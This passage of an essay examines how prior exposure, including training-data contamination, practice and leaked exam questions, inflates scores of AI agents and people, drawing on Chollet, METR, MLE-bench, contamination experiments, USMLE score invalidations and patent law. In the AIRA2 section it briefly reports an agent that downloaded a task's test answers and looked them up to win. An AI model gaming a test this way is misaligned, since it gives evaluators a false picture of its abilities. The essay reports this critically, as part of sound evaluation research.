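François Chollet goes further than Buckner and builds prior exposure into his definition of intelligence. He argues that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of its release to the public, players well below champion level found ways to beat it reliably. Its skill depended on situations close to those it had trained on.

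Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, therefore asks how efficiently a system turns what it already has into new skills. He summarises the contribution of each task as the expected value of

(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Priors are the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is roughly how far the test goes beyond what the system and its developers prepared for. Chollet then averages over a range of tasks, giving more weight to the ones people value more.

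His measure of priors shows how an earlier solution would count. Let H be the length of the shortest program that solves the task well enough, and let H′ be the length of the shortest program that produces this solution with the help of what the system already contains. Then

priors = (H − H′) / H.

Suppose H is 100 units. A candidate who knows the winner's write-up might need only 20 more, which gives priors of 0.8. One who knows only similar contests might need 70, which gives priors of 0.3. If both gain another 0.1 from experience and reach the same skill, the denominators are 0.9 and 0.4, so with equal generalisation difficulty the second candidate's result counts for 2.25 times as much. The first candidate's result would count for even less than this, because having the solution in advance also lowers the generalisation difficulty. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task adds almost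 nothing to priors, so having read the rest of the internet barely lowers a model's score.

The formula applies to people and AI systems alike. A Kaggle Grandmaster who brings tools from dozens of earlier contests would get less credit for a medal than a newcomer with the same score. But nobody can calculate the formula's quantities exactly for a real person or model. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with sufficiently similar priors. He also wants tests that nobody can practise for, with tasks that neither the system nor its developers know in advance. Benchmarks built from old contests and published papers fail both conditions for most current models.

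Chollet does, however, draw different conclusions from human and machine scores in one case. If a person plays chess at a high level, he thinks one can safely infer general intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program may have reached the same level by a method that works for nothing else. Chollet's distinction rests on whether the skill transfers, which is also the test that Millière and Rathkopf propose. They would presumably see mechanistic chauvinism only in a refusal to look at evidence that a particular machine's skill does transfer. The inference from human skill is also limited to ability built up over years, so it fails for a student who has memorised one proof or a baseliner who has studied the original paper's code.

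One can share Chollet's worry about scores without accepting his definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence is only efficiency in acquiring skills, but agrees that training data and prior knowledge can inflate performance on a particular task.

The deepest disagreement is about domain-level exposure. Suppose two engineers both score 50 on an audio task that neither has seen, one after ten years in the field and the other after ten weeks. The decomposition rates them equally because they have the same ability on unseen tasks of this kind. Chollet's measure rates the newcomer higher because she reached the same score with less experience. Both ratings are valid because they measure different things. An employer who needs an audio model next month should have no preference between the two, while one who expects to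 move staff into a new field might prefer the newcomer.

Safety frameworks mostly assess what an employer would first want to know, which is whether a system can do machine learning research, however it learned the field. That ability is what matters for precautions, so a model's results should not be discounted because it has read years' worth of textbooks, any more than an engineer's work should be discounted because of a doctorate. However, Chollet would require comparable priors to support a claim that a model is as intelligent as a researcher, and a language model and a PhD student do not have them.

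Chollet and Lampinen also give conflicting advice about preparation. Lampinen added examples to make the comparison fair, but Chollet's formula treats useful examples as experience and gives less credit for the skill that follows. An evaluator could follow both by giving people and models the same examples and counting those examples as experience for both. The model's training would still be a problem, because no prompt can make it equal to a person's education.

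Buckner's and Chollet's accounts suggest different defaults when nobody knows what a candidate has read. Buckner would not let critics hold a machine's training against it until they have accounted for human practice. Chollet would draw no conclusion about intelligence from a test that does not control for experience. In PaperBench, the baseliners' reading is unknown, and later models' reading is often unknown too. Under Buckner's rule, critics therefore could not claim that only the model had an unfair start, but the rule does not make the model's score evidence of what it could do with a paper that was not in its training data.

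## How much prior exposure raises the scores of people and of models

Buckner's and Chollet's defaults matter less where someone has measured how much prior exposure raises scores. Researchers have measured this in both people and models, but mostly for different kinds of exposure. They have studied the effect of knowing a field or a codebase in people, and the effect of contact with the test itself in models.

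### What familiarity is worth to people

A retest would be the most direct way to measure exposure gain in people. People usually score somewhat higher the second time they take a test, which psychologists call a retest effect. Some of the gain comes from knowing the format, and some may come from remembering the questions. To separate the two, a researcher can give half of the returning candidates the identical form and the other half an alternate form with new questions of the same kind and difficulty. If scores rose by, say, 8 points on the identical form and 5 on the alternate one, practice would account for 5 points and the other 3 would be exposure gain. None of the human baselines described so far includes this comparison. Results from short reasoning tests would also be a poor substitute, because a Kaggle contest or a replication takes days, and someone who remembers the idea still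 has far more work left to do.

Kwa and colleagues report that METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix the same issues, but this range comes from only four issues. On the two that the earlier section did not describe, the maintainers took 5 minutes each and the contractors took 69 and 93 minutes. The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12. All four issues took maintainers 20 minutes or less. METR has no contractor times for two other issues, one of which took a maintainer almost four hours. The ratio would probably be lower for longer work, because a newcomer has to learn how the repository works whether the repair is short or long.

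Contractors often did not know the tools and techniques in the codebase, or had to remind themselves what a statistical method was, while the AI models knew the tools but struggled with the larger context. One issue only required simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer about five minutes, yet the models failed it in roughly 30 attempts. One cannot attribute the whole gap between maintainers and contractors to familiarity, because METR did not randomly assign people to the two groups, and whoever wrote the issues was presumably writing for colleagues.

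METR did randomise in another study. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real issues from those projects, of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Becker and colleagues then estimated

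S = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time with AI forbidden) − 1.

The developers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed to complete an issue by 24%, and after the study they still believed that it had reduced it by 20%. The measured time increased by 19%, so an issue that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it.

One plausible explanation for the slowdown is that the developers knew their projects so well that the tools had little to add. Becker and colleagues cite earlier research in which less experienced workers gained more from AI, and they chose experts partly for that reason. The trial included only insiders, so it cannot show how newcomers to the same projects would have fared. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed.

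They also mention an experiment by Peng and colleagues with the opposite result, a 56% speedup, in which developers wrote a very basic web server. They point out that this task probably resembles much of the model's training data, which may give the AI an unfair advantage over people. The two studies thus differ in who had prior exposure, since the model was familiar with tasks like the web server and the people were familiar with the open-source projects. The studies also differ in tools and difficulty, so prior exposure may explain only part of the difference in results.

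The 19% figure applies to the tools of early 2025. METR published a follow-up in February 2026. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, METR warned of selection effects among the newly recruited developers and called that evidence "very weak". For example, developers who rely heavily on AI might stay away from a trial that could forbid it. I would not use either study to estimate how much familiarity changes the value of today's tools.

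### MLE-bench's two tests for contamination

Chan and colleagues tested in two ways whether GPT-4o owed its medals to what it had read about the contests. For the first test, they took each contest's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. They ran these documents through GPT-4o's base model and recorded the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word), given all the tokens before it. A document's familiarity is the mean of these probabilities:

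familiarity = (1/n) Σ p(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

where n is the number of tokens. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they have trained on, so a high value hints at exposure. Chan and colleagues averaged the values for each contest and compared them with the agent's score, rescaled between the score of Kaggle's sample submission and that of a gold medal. They found no correlation.

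This test would miss several kinds of gain from exposure. If GPT-4o's training data covered all 75 contests and raised its score equally on each, the test would find no correlation, because it only compares more familiar contests with less familiar ones. The test could also miss a gain because of difficulty, since people may write more about hard contests, where the model is least likely to do well. The measure of familiarity is also crude, because the model assigns high probabilities to a post made up of stock phrases even if the post was not in its training data.

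For the second test, Chan and colleagues rewrote all 75 contest descriptions by hand, removing the contest's name, every mention of Kaggle and any text the agent did not strictly need. An agent that recognised contests and recalled their solutions should have done worse with the new descriptions. Over ten runs of the benchmark, GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the new descriptions and 8.5% with the originals.

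The standard errors are 1.0 and 0.6 points, so the difference has a standard error of √(1.0² + 0.6²), or about 1.2 points. The 95% interval for the drop caused by the disguise is therefore roughly −2.2 to +2.4 points. This rules out a large effect, but recognition could still have accounted for 2 points, nearly a quarter of GPT-4o's medals. The disguise also changed only the description. A model could still tell that a task involved finding whale calls in short recordings, and if it had learned the winner's approach to such recordings, it could apply that approach without knowing where it came from.

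Chan and colleagues acknowledge that subtler effects are possible and make no guarantees about future models. GPT-4o won so few medals that it may have been unable to carry out a winning solution even if it remembered one. A stronger model could make better use of what it has read, but it would also need the help less. The 2024 result therefore does not show whether a 2026 agent would gain more or less from prior exposure than GPT-4o.

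### Planting the test in the training data

Researchers don't have to guess whether a model's training data included a test if they put it there themselves. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, from scratch. The training text was otherwise clean but included between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models then had to write out solutions to the same problems.

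Models that had seen up to 10 copies of the problems and solutions did about as badly as models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorized the solutions and could not adapt them. For the largest model, 100 copies would make up about 2% of the training text. No Kaggle winner's write-up makes up nearly that large a share.

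However, exposure had a measurable effect at far fewer copies than it took to raise scores. After training on a single copy, nearly all of the models predicted the test text better than Schaeffer and colleagues estimate any amount of clean training would have allowed. This may be one reason why familiarity and performance are not correlated in MLE-bench, since a model can predict a document's text well and still be unable to use it.

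Longer solutions were also harder to recite. The longest in MATH is 1,949 tokens, and the code for a research task can be much longer. Adding some randomness to the model's choice of words also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models, by a factor of up to 40. An agent that writes and revises code for a day is therefore unlikely to be reciting all of it.

But these models could barely solve any problems on their own, so almost their entire score came from prior exposure. A capable agent needs much less from a write-up. If it remembers only that the winner averaged two types of network, it can write the code itself. Chan and colleagues found this reuse of strategy hard to detect, and the experiment with MATH does not measure it.

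### Near-copies and practice

Practice on very similar items falls between exposure to a single test item and exposure to a whole field. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a hypothetical model that has seen 3 school mathematics problems of some type with one that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason its way through the next problem, while the second can complete a familiar pattern, much like "muscle memory". The guide counts this as a milder form of contamination than having seen the test. A pupil who had worked through 10,000 such problems would have the same advantage, but her teacher would consider it practice rather than contamination.

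In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data, for "semantic duplicates", texts with the same meaning as a test item in different words. The usual filters miss these because they look for matching strings. The researchers converted all of the fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of the earlier training data into numerical vectors that represent meaning. They then found the 100 closest matches to each test item and used another AI model to identify which were duplicates.

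The search found at least one duplicate for 77.5% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Checking only the closest match for each problem would have given 28.4%, so a more thorough search would probably find more. The search also found exact copies of about half the items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, but none for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that require several steps of reasoning.

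They then measured how much such exposure raises scores. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of a test's items, with worked reasoning from a stronger model, and tested it on both halves. The scores below are percentages, and the last two columns are differences between scores.

| Test | Before | Unseen half | Seen half | Gain on unseen items | Extra gain on seen items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
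| MuSR (mysteries) | 66.0 | 87.3 | 87.9 | 21.3 | 0.6 |
| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 36.9 | 43.4 | 48.4 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46.4 | 48.8 | 63.0 | 2.4 | 14.2 |

This experiment is close to a retest with identical and alternate forms. Almost all of the gain on MuSR came from practice, while most of the gain on MBPP depended on having seen the items. The ZebraLogic figures are harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on many of the puzzles before the experiment began. The MBPP figures are noisy, since scores on the two halves of that test differed by about 6 points even without the experiment's training.

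Practice on MuSR did not help the fine-tuned model on True Detective, another set of mysteries, where it scored 27.7%, compared with 28.3% before fine-tuning. The 21-point gain applies to other MuSR mysteries but not to mysteries from elsewhere. Kaggle contests vary more than MuSR's stories do, so I expect practice on one contest to help less with the next.

In a second experiment with a more realistic amount of exposure, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded versions of half of the MuSR items. The model scored 66.4% on that half and 54.4% on the other, while a model trained only on clean examples scored 50.0%. They report a 12-point gain on seen items, which matches the gap between the two halves rather than the gap to the clean model. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3, the advantage on seen items was similar, but the model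 did no better on the unseen half than it did under clean training, so the wider gain from practice did not replicate.

### An agent that learns from earlier contests

The closest parallel to an experienced Kaggle contestant is HASTE, an agent that keeps notes from one contest to the next (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026, *Why Solve It Twice?*). After each contest, a language model reviews the agent's experiments and writes two to five lessons about what helped and what failed. It then sorts the lessons by whether they apply to any machine learning task, to one domain such as images or text, or only to that contest. One general lesson, much like those a Grandmaster brings to a new contest, is that combining a strong model with a weaker one can reduce the score.

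Kim and colleagues ran HASTE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 22 contests of MLE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the benchmark. The agent won medals in nine contests (40.9%) on its first pass. It later returned to the contests with more lessons, but only general and domain ones, and its total rose to 17 medals (77.3%). The average number of improvement rounds it needed to reach its best score fell from 16.3 to 7.8.

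The increase overstates what the lessons contributed. Kim and colleagues retried only the 13 contests in which the agent had failed, so its medal count could not go down. A second attempt helps even without notes. Chan and colleagues found that o1-preview's medal rate doubled, to 34.1%, when they counted the best of eight independent attempts. The agent also had lessons during the first pass. Kim and colleagues list 5 to 59 lessons for those runs, and the agent already had 50 on its first attempt at three of the eight contests it won on the retry.

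The agent may also have gained more than domain-level exposure, because a lesson marked as general can come from the same contest that the agent retries. One set of hints for image tasks, for instance, came from a contest on recognising cacti in aerial photographs, one of the eight that the agent won when it retried them. The process removes names and exact scores from general lessons, but a lesson can still describe what worked on a particular dataset.

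A smaller experiment used the same 159 lessons and changed only how many the agent saw. The agent won medals in all eight contests when it saw a relevant selection, in five when it saw every lesson, and in five when it saw none. The selection included lessons from earlier runs of the same contest, so the experiment measures item-level and domain-level exposure together. Kim and colleagues suggest that the contest-specific lessons gave the agent a good starting point on the harder tasks. With eight contests and one run of each, the difference in medals could also easily be chance (p = 0.10).

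The run with all 159 lessons included every lesson in the winning selection, yet it did no better on medals than the run with no lessons. Based on the logs, Kim and colleagues think the relevant lessons were lost among unrelated ones.

### Recall and reasoning in a strong agent

HASTE's notes can be inspected, but no one can inspect what a model remembers from its training in the same way, and this matters more as agents improve. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tries many solutions in parallel and builds on the best. On 30 contests from MLE-bench, it finished ahead of about 81.5% of leaderboard entries on average after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say it is difficult to tell how much of the improvement is reasoning and how much is "latent data retrieval". Winning solutions are public, so a longer search may just give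 the model more chances to recall one. They call for tests on private benchmarks, but also see a practical case for treating published solutions as "fair game" if the aim is to improve on them.

They do report that noise in the evaluation, not memorisation, explains why the scores of earlier agents fell during long runs. But that finding is about overfitting to data the agent uses during the contest, and does not address what the model learned about the contest in training.

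Hambardzumyan and colleagues found another way prior exposure can raise scores when they examined their agent's code on a different set of 20 research tasks. The agent beat the best published result on 11 tasks, but its advantage was suspect on 5 of them. On one, it downloaded the test answers and looked them up. On another, a coding task, it picked a ready-made model that had probably trained on the test problems. Such training would raise the score even if the agent's own language model had never seen the problems. The six wins that were not suspect came mostly from tasks on molecules and forecasting in which the agent trained its models from scratch.

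### An experiment that would compare people and models

None of these studies shows whether people or models gain more from prior exposure. METR measured minutes saved by people who knew a codebase, while Spiesberger and colleagues measured points gained by a model that had seen test items. Comparing these gains would require testing people and models on the same tasks with the same known exposure.

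*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) provides a design for the model's half of such an experiment. It mixes 200 questions from a reading test into a model's further training and holds back another 200. A matching copy of the model trains on the same background text in the same order, without the questions. For each pair of models, the exposure gain is

D = (seen − held-out score, contaminated model) − (seen − held-out score, clean model).

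Suppose the contaminated model scores 60 on the seen questions and 48 on the held-out ones, while the clean model scores 50 and 47. The contaminated model's gap is 12 points and the clean model's is 3, so D, the difference between the gaps, is 9 points. Subtracting the clean model's gap removes any difference in difficulty between the two sets. Exposure may also have raised the contaminated model's score on the held-out questions, but here by 1 point at most. The study repeats the comparison with five pairs of models because a single training run can be misleading.

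For research tasks, evaluators could write new problems and keep the solutions private. They would add write-ups for a random half of the problems to the training of one copy of the model. Some weeks before the test, each baseliner would read write-ups for their own random half. Everyone would then attempt the problems without looking anything up. Since different people would have read about different problems, evaluators could compare attempts at the same problem with and without prior reading. If D were larger for the model than for the people, uncorrected scores would overstate the model's performance relative to the people's by the difference.

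The hardest choice would be how much exposure to give the model, because one careful reading by a person has no obvious equivalent in training. Evaluators would have to vary the number of exposures and the delay before the test, and report the gains for each. They would also need a model they can train further, which limits outside evaluators to models with public weights. The human half is feasible by METR's standards. Twenty baseliners who each spent eight hours on each of four problems would need 640 hours, about a quarter of the hours METR collected for its time-horizon study. That would give 40 attempts with prior reading and 40 without, enough to detect a large gain but not one of a few points.

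## What exam rules allow and forbid candidates to have seen

Exam boards rely on general rules because they cannot measure how many marks each candidate gained from earlier reading. These rules treat domain-level and item-level exposure in opposite ways. A candidate may study the subject for as many years as she likes and her result still counts in full, but it is void if she saw the actual questions in advance. People who argue that evaluators should overlook a model's reading because they overlook a person's are therefore considering only the lenient standard for domain-level exposure.

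The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), a series of exams that state authorities rely on when they license doctors, applies both standards. Candidates prepare through years of medical school, but the rules on "irregular behavior" in USMLE (2025) forbid them to seek or possess unauthorised access to exam materials, or to post or discuss the questions anywhere afterwards. A breach puts a permanent note on the candidate's transcript and can lead to a ban from future exams.

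### Open-book and closed-book exams

In a closed-book exam, candidates can use only what they remember. The USMLE, the US medical licensing exam, is closed-book and bans formulas, notes and study materials from the secure areas of test centres. In an open-book exam, candidates may consult notes or set texts. Neither format limits what candidates may have read beforehand. A closed-book score reflects what someone has learned and retained, while an open-book score, according to *Comparison of open and closed book test for admission in medical school*, could show how a student uses available knowledge rather than how much she has memorised.

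Research is mixed on how much open books raise exam scores. *STEM exam performance*, a review and meta-analysis, found that average marks were 5.91 higher with open books (95% confidence interval 2.79 to 9.04), although three of the studies it covers reported no significant difference. *Evolving Assessment in Medical Education*, a review of open-book exams in medicine, cites two comparisons, by Durning and colleagues and by Erlich, that found similar results in both formats. Durning and colleagues also found that practice tests and instruction in the format could improve open-book performance, since students often have little experience of it. In Erlich's study, most students who did below average with open books also got low ratings for command of information from the doctors supervising them in practice, which suggests that a book does not make up for weak knowledge.

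Access to books may also affect what people remember later. *Open-Book Versus Closed-Book Tests in University Classes* (Rummer, Schweppe and Schwede, 2019) compared two parallel courses in cognitive psychology. In seven lessons, all students answered two or three questions about the lesson, but only one group could use notes and course materials. The closed-book group did better on a surprise test in the eighth week and on the related questions in the final exam six weeks later. If this holds for researchers, a baseliner who once looked something up in a paper may remember less of it than one who had to recall it.

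### Questions that a book does not answer

An open-book question fails if candidates can copy the answer from the book, so question writers ask for a step that isn't in the book. "What is the usual dose of this drug?" only tests whether the candidate can use an index. If the question describes a patient with failing kidneys who already takes two other drugs, and asks what to prescribe, the candidate has to find several facts and combine them. A tight time limit also helps, because a candidate who has to look up everything will not finish.

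The Fundamentals of Engineering exam, an early step towards an engineering licence in the United States, gives candidates a searchable on-screen handbook of formulas. Candidates must still recognise which formula fits the problem.

*Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains* sorted questions from a medical school exam into those that ask students to recall something and those that ask them to understand or apply it. Its statistical model implies that open books multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.9 for the recall questions and by about 2.3 for the understand-or-apply questions. If half of the students would get a question right with closed books, then with open books about 74% would get it right if it is a recall question, and about 69% if it is an understand-or-apply question. Open books therefore help less with understand-or-apply questions, but they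 still help substantially.

### Why preknowledge makes a score misleading

Testing specialists call advance sight of the actual questions item preknowledge, and they call the leaked questions compromised. Belov (2015), in *Comparing the Performance of Eight Item Preknowledge Detection Statistics*, treats the scores of candidates with preknowledge as simply invalid. The models that testing bodies use to turn answers into estimates of ability show why. In a common one, the chance that a candidate answers a question correctly is

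p = σ(a · (θ − b)),

where θ is her ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. The function σ is the same as in METR's formula for the time horizon. A correct answer to a hard question is evidence that θ is high.

*Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (2020) extends a model of this kind to leaked questions by assuming that a candidate who has seen a question always answers it correctly, whatever her ability. Her correct answer is therefore not evidence about θ.

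The effect on a whole test is easy to calculate. Let q be the share of questions that a candidate would get right unaided, and m the share that she has seen. Her expected score is

score = m + (1 − m) · q,

and her exposure gain is m · (1 − q). Three very different candidates can then get the same score:

| Share of questions seen (m) | Share she would get right unaided (q) | Exposure gain | Expected score |
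|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | 0 points | 65% |
| 30% | 50% | 15 points | 65% |
| 50% | 30% | 35 points | 65% |

An examiner who sees only the 65% cannot tell which of the three candidates is which.

The formula does not depend on how the candidate came to see the questions. If she buys a practice booklet in good faith and the seller has filled it with stolen questions, she has done nothing wrong, but her score is as misleading as if she had stolen them herself.

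Nobody calls a student's score invalid because she learned from a textbook which drug treats a disease, even though she knew the answer before she saw the question. A cheat with a leaked list may have memorised the same fact, but their scores differ in what they show, because an exam covers only a small sample of what a doctor should know. The student could not tell which facts the board would choose, so the share of the sample she knows is a fair estimate of the share she knows overall. The cheat learned the sample itself, so the cheat's score doesn't show how much of the rest they know.

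A model trained on most published papers has learned from many papers besides those in the test, so its success on tasks that withhold a paper's method may be a fair estimate of how many published methods it knows. That would be a valid result for an exam on the literature, where reading the papers is legitimate preparation. But evaluators want to predict how the model will do on open problems, which have no published method to recall. For that purpose, the same reading can amount to preknowledge of the answers.

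### How testing bodies detect preknowledge

Belov notes that preknowledge, which means having seen exam questions in advance, is hard to detect, partly because the board does not know which candidates have it. Investigators look for candidates who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong, or whose answers are too similar to someone else's. They also compare scores on old and new questions, and look for correct answers given unusually fast.

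Looking only for surprising correct answers usually misses many cases of preknowledge (knowing questions before the exam) and raises many false alarms, as Qian and colleagues (2016) point out in *Using Response Time to Detect Item Preknowledge in Computer-Based Licensure Examinations*. They therefore added response times. They estimated normal response times from candidates who took an exam soon after its introduction, then checked later candidates, who might have heard about the questions. In one licensing exam, 2 of 111 questions appeared to have leaked, and 2 of 1,172 candidates showed signs of preknowledge on several questions. They found no sign of preknowledge in another exam, which chose each question according to the candidate's earlier answers.

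*A Statistical Test for the Detection of Item Compromise*, by van der Linden and Belov, describes a newer method for finding leaked questions, which counts the correct answers from candidates with suspicious response times. In the paper's examples, the method detected a leak almost every time with no more than ten candidates who knew the question in advance, if the question was difficult and distinguished well between stronger and weaker candidates.

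All of these methods need an accurate description of normal behaviour. The method in *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data and Application to Cheating Detection* (2019) attributes any departure from its baseline model to preknowledge, but there can be other causes, such as a test that measures two abilities when the model assumes one. Simulations suggest that the method tolerates several such errors, but the paper advises caution because the method's assumptions are strong and an accusation of cheating is serious.

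The comparison between old and new questions transfers best to AI systems, since evaluators can test a model on contests from before and after its training data ended. Response time is less useful because a model generates recalled and newly worked-out text at about the same speed, though it may reason more briefly when it can recall the answer.

### The medical licensing scores invalidated in 2024

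On January 31, 2024, USMLE (2024) announced that it had found a pattern of anomalous exam performance "associated with Nepal" and was invalidating the scores of a group of candidates. It added that highly irregular patterns can indicate earlier access to secure exam content. MDedge's *Judge Won't Overturn Invalidated USMLE Scores* reports that 832 medical graduates were affected.

The published case against the flagged candidates is statistical. In a June 2024 list of common questions, USMLE said that each candidate's performance data contained irregularities so rare that normal testing would produce them less than once in 100 million cases. If that figure is right, testing a million honest candidates would produce about 0.01 false alarms on average. However, the figure is not the probability that a flagged candidate was honest, and it depends on the model of normal conditions. For instance,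 if many candidates had attended a course that taught the same mistakes, their answers could be much more alike than the model predicts, even without a leak.

USMLE's January 2024 policy for these candidates separates the validity of a score from the candidate's conduct. The programme could invalidate a score if it had a "good faith basis" for questioning whether the score measured competence. Under the policy, such doubt does not necessarily imply that misconduct occurred or that the candidate knew of any. Accusations of misconduct go through a different procedure. Under the 2025 rules, if there is no direct evidence such as a recording, a committee can find misconduct only if it concludes that misconduct is more likely than not.

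USMLE offered candidates a new exam instead of estimating how many marks preknowledge had added and subtracting them. Candidates had 15 days to choose a free retake or ask for reconsideration. If reconsideration failed, they could appeal or take the retake. Those who took no action or failed the retake lost access to the exams for three years, and another failure after the suspension meant a permanent ban. If a candidate passed, her transcript showed the new result and listed the old one as "Score Not Available".

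The policy covers only scores at or above the pass mark. USMLE thus questioned success more closely than failure, and Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers treat language models the same way. Here the asymmetry is justified, because preknowledge can turn a fail into a pass but not the reverse, and only a pass helps someone get a licence.

Latika Giri, one of the doctors, asked a federal court to restore the scores temporarily. Judge Christopher Cooper refused on February 23, 2024. He gave most weight to public safety because the case concerned doctors' credentials, MDedge reports. Giri and another Nepali doctor, Swechha Shrestha, claimed that the National Board of Medical Examiners had unlawfully thrown out their scores because of their ethnicity and national origin. Cooper dismissed the suit in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against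 Medical Examiners* (2025). He ruled that the two had waived their claims by signing release forms and had not stated valid discrimination claims anyway. He made both decisions without a trial on whether any particular candidate had seen the questions.

### Past papers and coaching

Past papers, practice tests and coaching fall between studying a subject and seeing the questions. Exam boards generally accept them, and many publish old questions themselves. A candidate who has worked through past papers is less likely to lose marks because the format confuses her. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's online guidance, *Rights and Responsibilities of Test Takers*, lists among candidates' rights an explanation of the test's purpose and of the kinds of test involved. Lampinen's examples gave language models a similar orientation.

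The main professional guidance is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) has published them with the American Educational Research Association and the American Psychological Association since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. Standard 1.7 of the 2014 edition requires anyone who claims that practice and coaching have essentially no effect on results to document how much scores change with them, but it does not forbid coaching.

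*Test Security Standards*, a guide for regulatory agencies, quotes a standard under which testing bodies should make reasonable efforts to remove opportunities for fraud. NCME (2019), in a position statement on test security, says candidates share responsibility and should prepare honestly, in fairness to themselves and others.

If applied to AI benchmarks, Standard 1.7 would put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that contamination makes no difference. Chan and colleagues' test with disguised contest descriptions partly meets that burden.

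Coaching can also make a score misleading without anyone breaking a rule. If an exam board changes little except the numbers in its questions from year to year, candidates can learn the pattern without understanding the subject. Olmo 3's practice on the MuSR mysteries had a similar effect, since it did not help with mysteries from another source. A board that discovered this would have no grounds to punish the candidates, but good reason to write more varied questions.

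### Where the comparison with exams breaks down

A Kaggle contestant who studies earlier contests is like an exam candidate who practises on past papers. By that standard, evaluators should not penalise an agent because its model has trained on other contests. But past papers date from before the exam, whereas an agent's model may have trained on write-ups of later editions of the same contest. The model may also have trained on thousands of contests, while a person studies a few dozen at most.

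The more serious problem is that MLE-bench consists of past Kaggle competitions, many with published solutions. Training a model on a winner's write-up can have the same effect as leaking it the exam answers. USMLE forbids candidates to discuss its questions, but Kaggle contestants were free to publish their solutions, and a developer may have collected them without thinking of any benchmark. As with the candidate who bought the booklet in good faith, the absence of wrongdoing is no reason to trust the model's score.

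But a write-up is usually worth less than a leaked answer. A candidate who has memorised the answer to a multiple-choice question only has to mark it, so it makes sense to assume that she succeeds every time. An agent that remembers a write-up still has to write the code, train the models and fix the errors. Let q now be the agent's chance of a medal in an unseen contest, r its chance in a contest whose write-up it trained on, and m the share of such contests in the benchmark. The exposure gain is then

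m · (r − q).

If q is 40% and r and m are both 50%, the gain is 5 percentage points. It would be 30 points if the write-up guaranteed a medal. If the agent cannot use what it read, as may have been true of GPT-4o, r equals q and there is no gain.

An exam board can void a score without knowing r, because it can give the candidate a different set of questions. Evaluators have fewer spare tasks, and a new contest or research problem takes far more work to prepare than a multiple-choice question. If they voided every result on a contest with a public write-up, they might have to discard most MLE-bench results for any recent model. They therefore have more reason than an exam board to measure the exposure gain, even if a new test would give a cleaner answer.

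A replication task resembles an open-book exam in which the paper is the permitted book and its original code is a forbidden answer key. However, writers of open-book exams try to set questions whose answers aren't in the book, while a paper contains the results that the candidate has to reproduce. PaperBench runs each submission afresh to guard against copied numbers.

Exam boards also write new questions, because an invigilator can keep notes out of the room but cannot check what candidates remember. Replication tasks like PaperBench's have to use existing papers, so a model or a human baseliner may remember part of the answer key.

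Even when both sides can consult the same material, a model can process a paper in seconds, while a person may need hours to read and understand it. Having already read the paper could save a human baseliner a noticeable part of her 48 hours but save the model almost no time. In a replication task, earlier reading of the paper may therefore favour the humans, while earlier exposure to the code favours whichever side can remember and use more of it.

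## What patent law and research norms say about using published work

Patent offices compare an invention with everything that was already public, regardless of what the inventor has read. Journals and universities expect researchers to build on published work, provided they cite it. All of these institutions value originality without limiting prior reading, whereas an exam board voids a candidate's score if she saw the questions in advance. Someone who thinks evaluators worry too much about contamination can therefore cite patent law and research norms in support. Whether the comparison helps their case depends on what those institutions reward.

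### Novelty and obviousness

A patent gives its owner the right, for a limited time, to stop others from using an invention. The application includes claims, which are numbered sentences that define what the applicant wants to protect. An examiner compares each claim with the prior art, which is what was available to the public before the filing date, including earlier patents, printed publications, and products in public use or on sale.

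The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) describes two tests for a patent claim in its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A claim fails the novelty test if a single earlier disclosure contains every element of it. It fails the obviousness test if its differences from the prior art would have been obvious, before the filing date, to "a person having ordinary skill in the art", where "art" means the technical field.

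Suppose an engineer's patent application claims a whale detector that turns recordings into images, runs a neural network on them, and averages the results over overlapping stretches of sound. If a blog post from the year before describes all three steps, the claim is not novel. If the post describes only the first two and a paper on speech recognition describes the averaging, the claim is novel but may still be obvious, because an ordinary audio engineer might have combined the two sources. Whether such software qualifies for a patent at all is a separate question.

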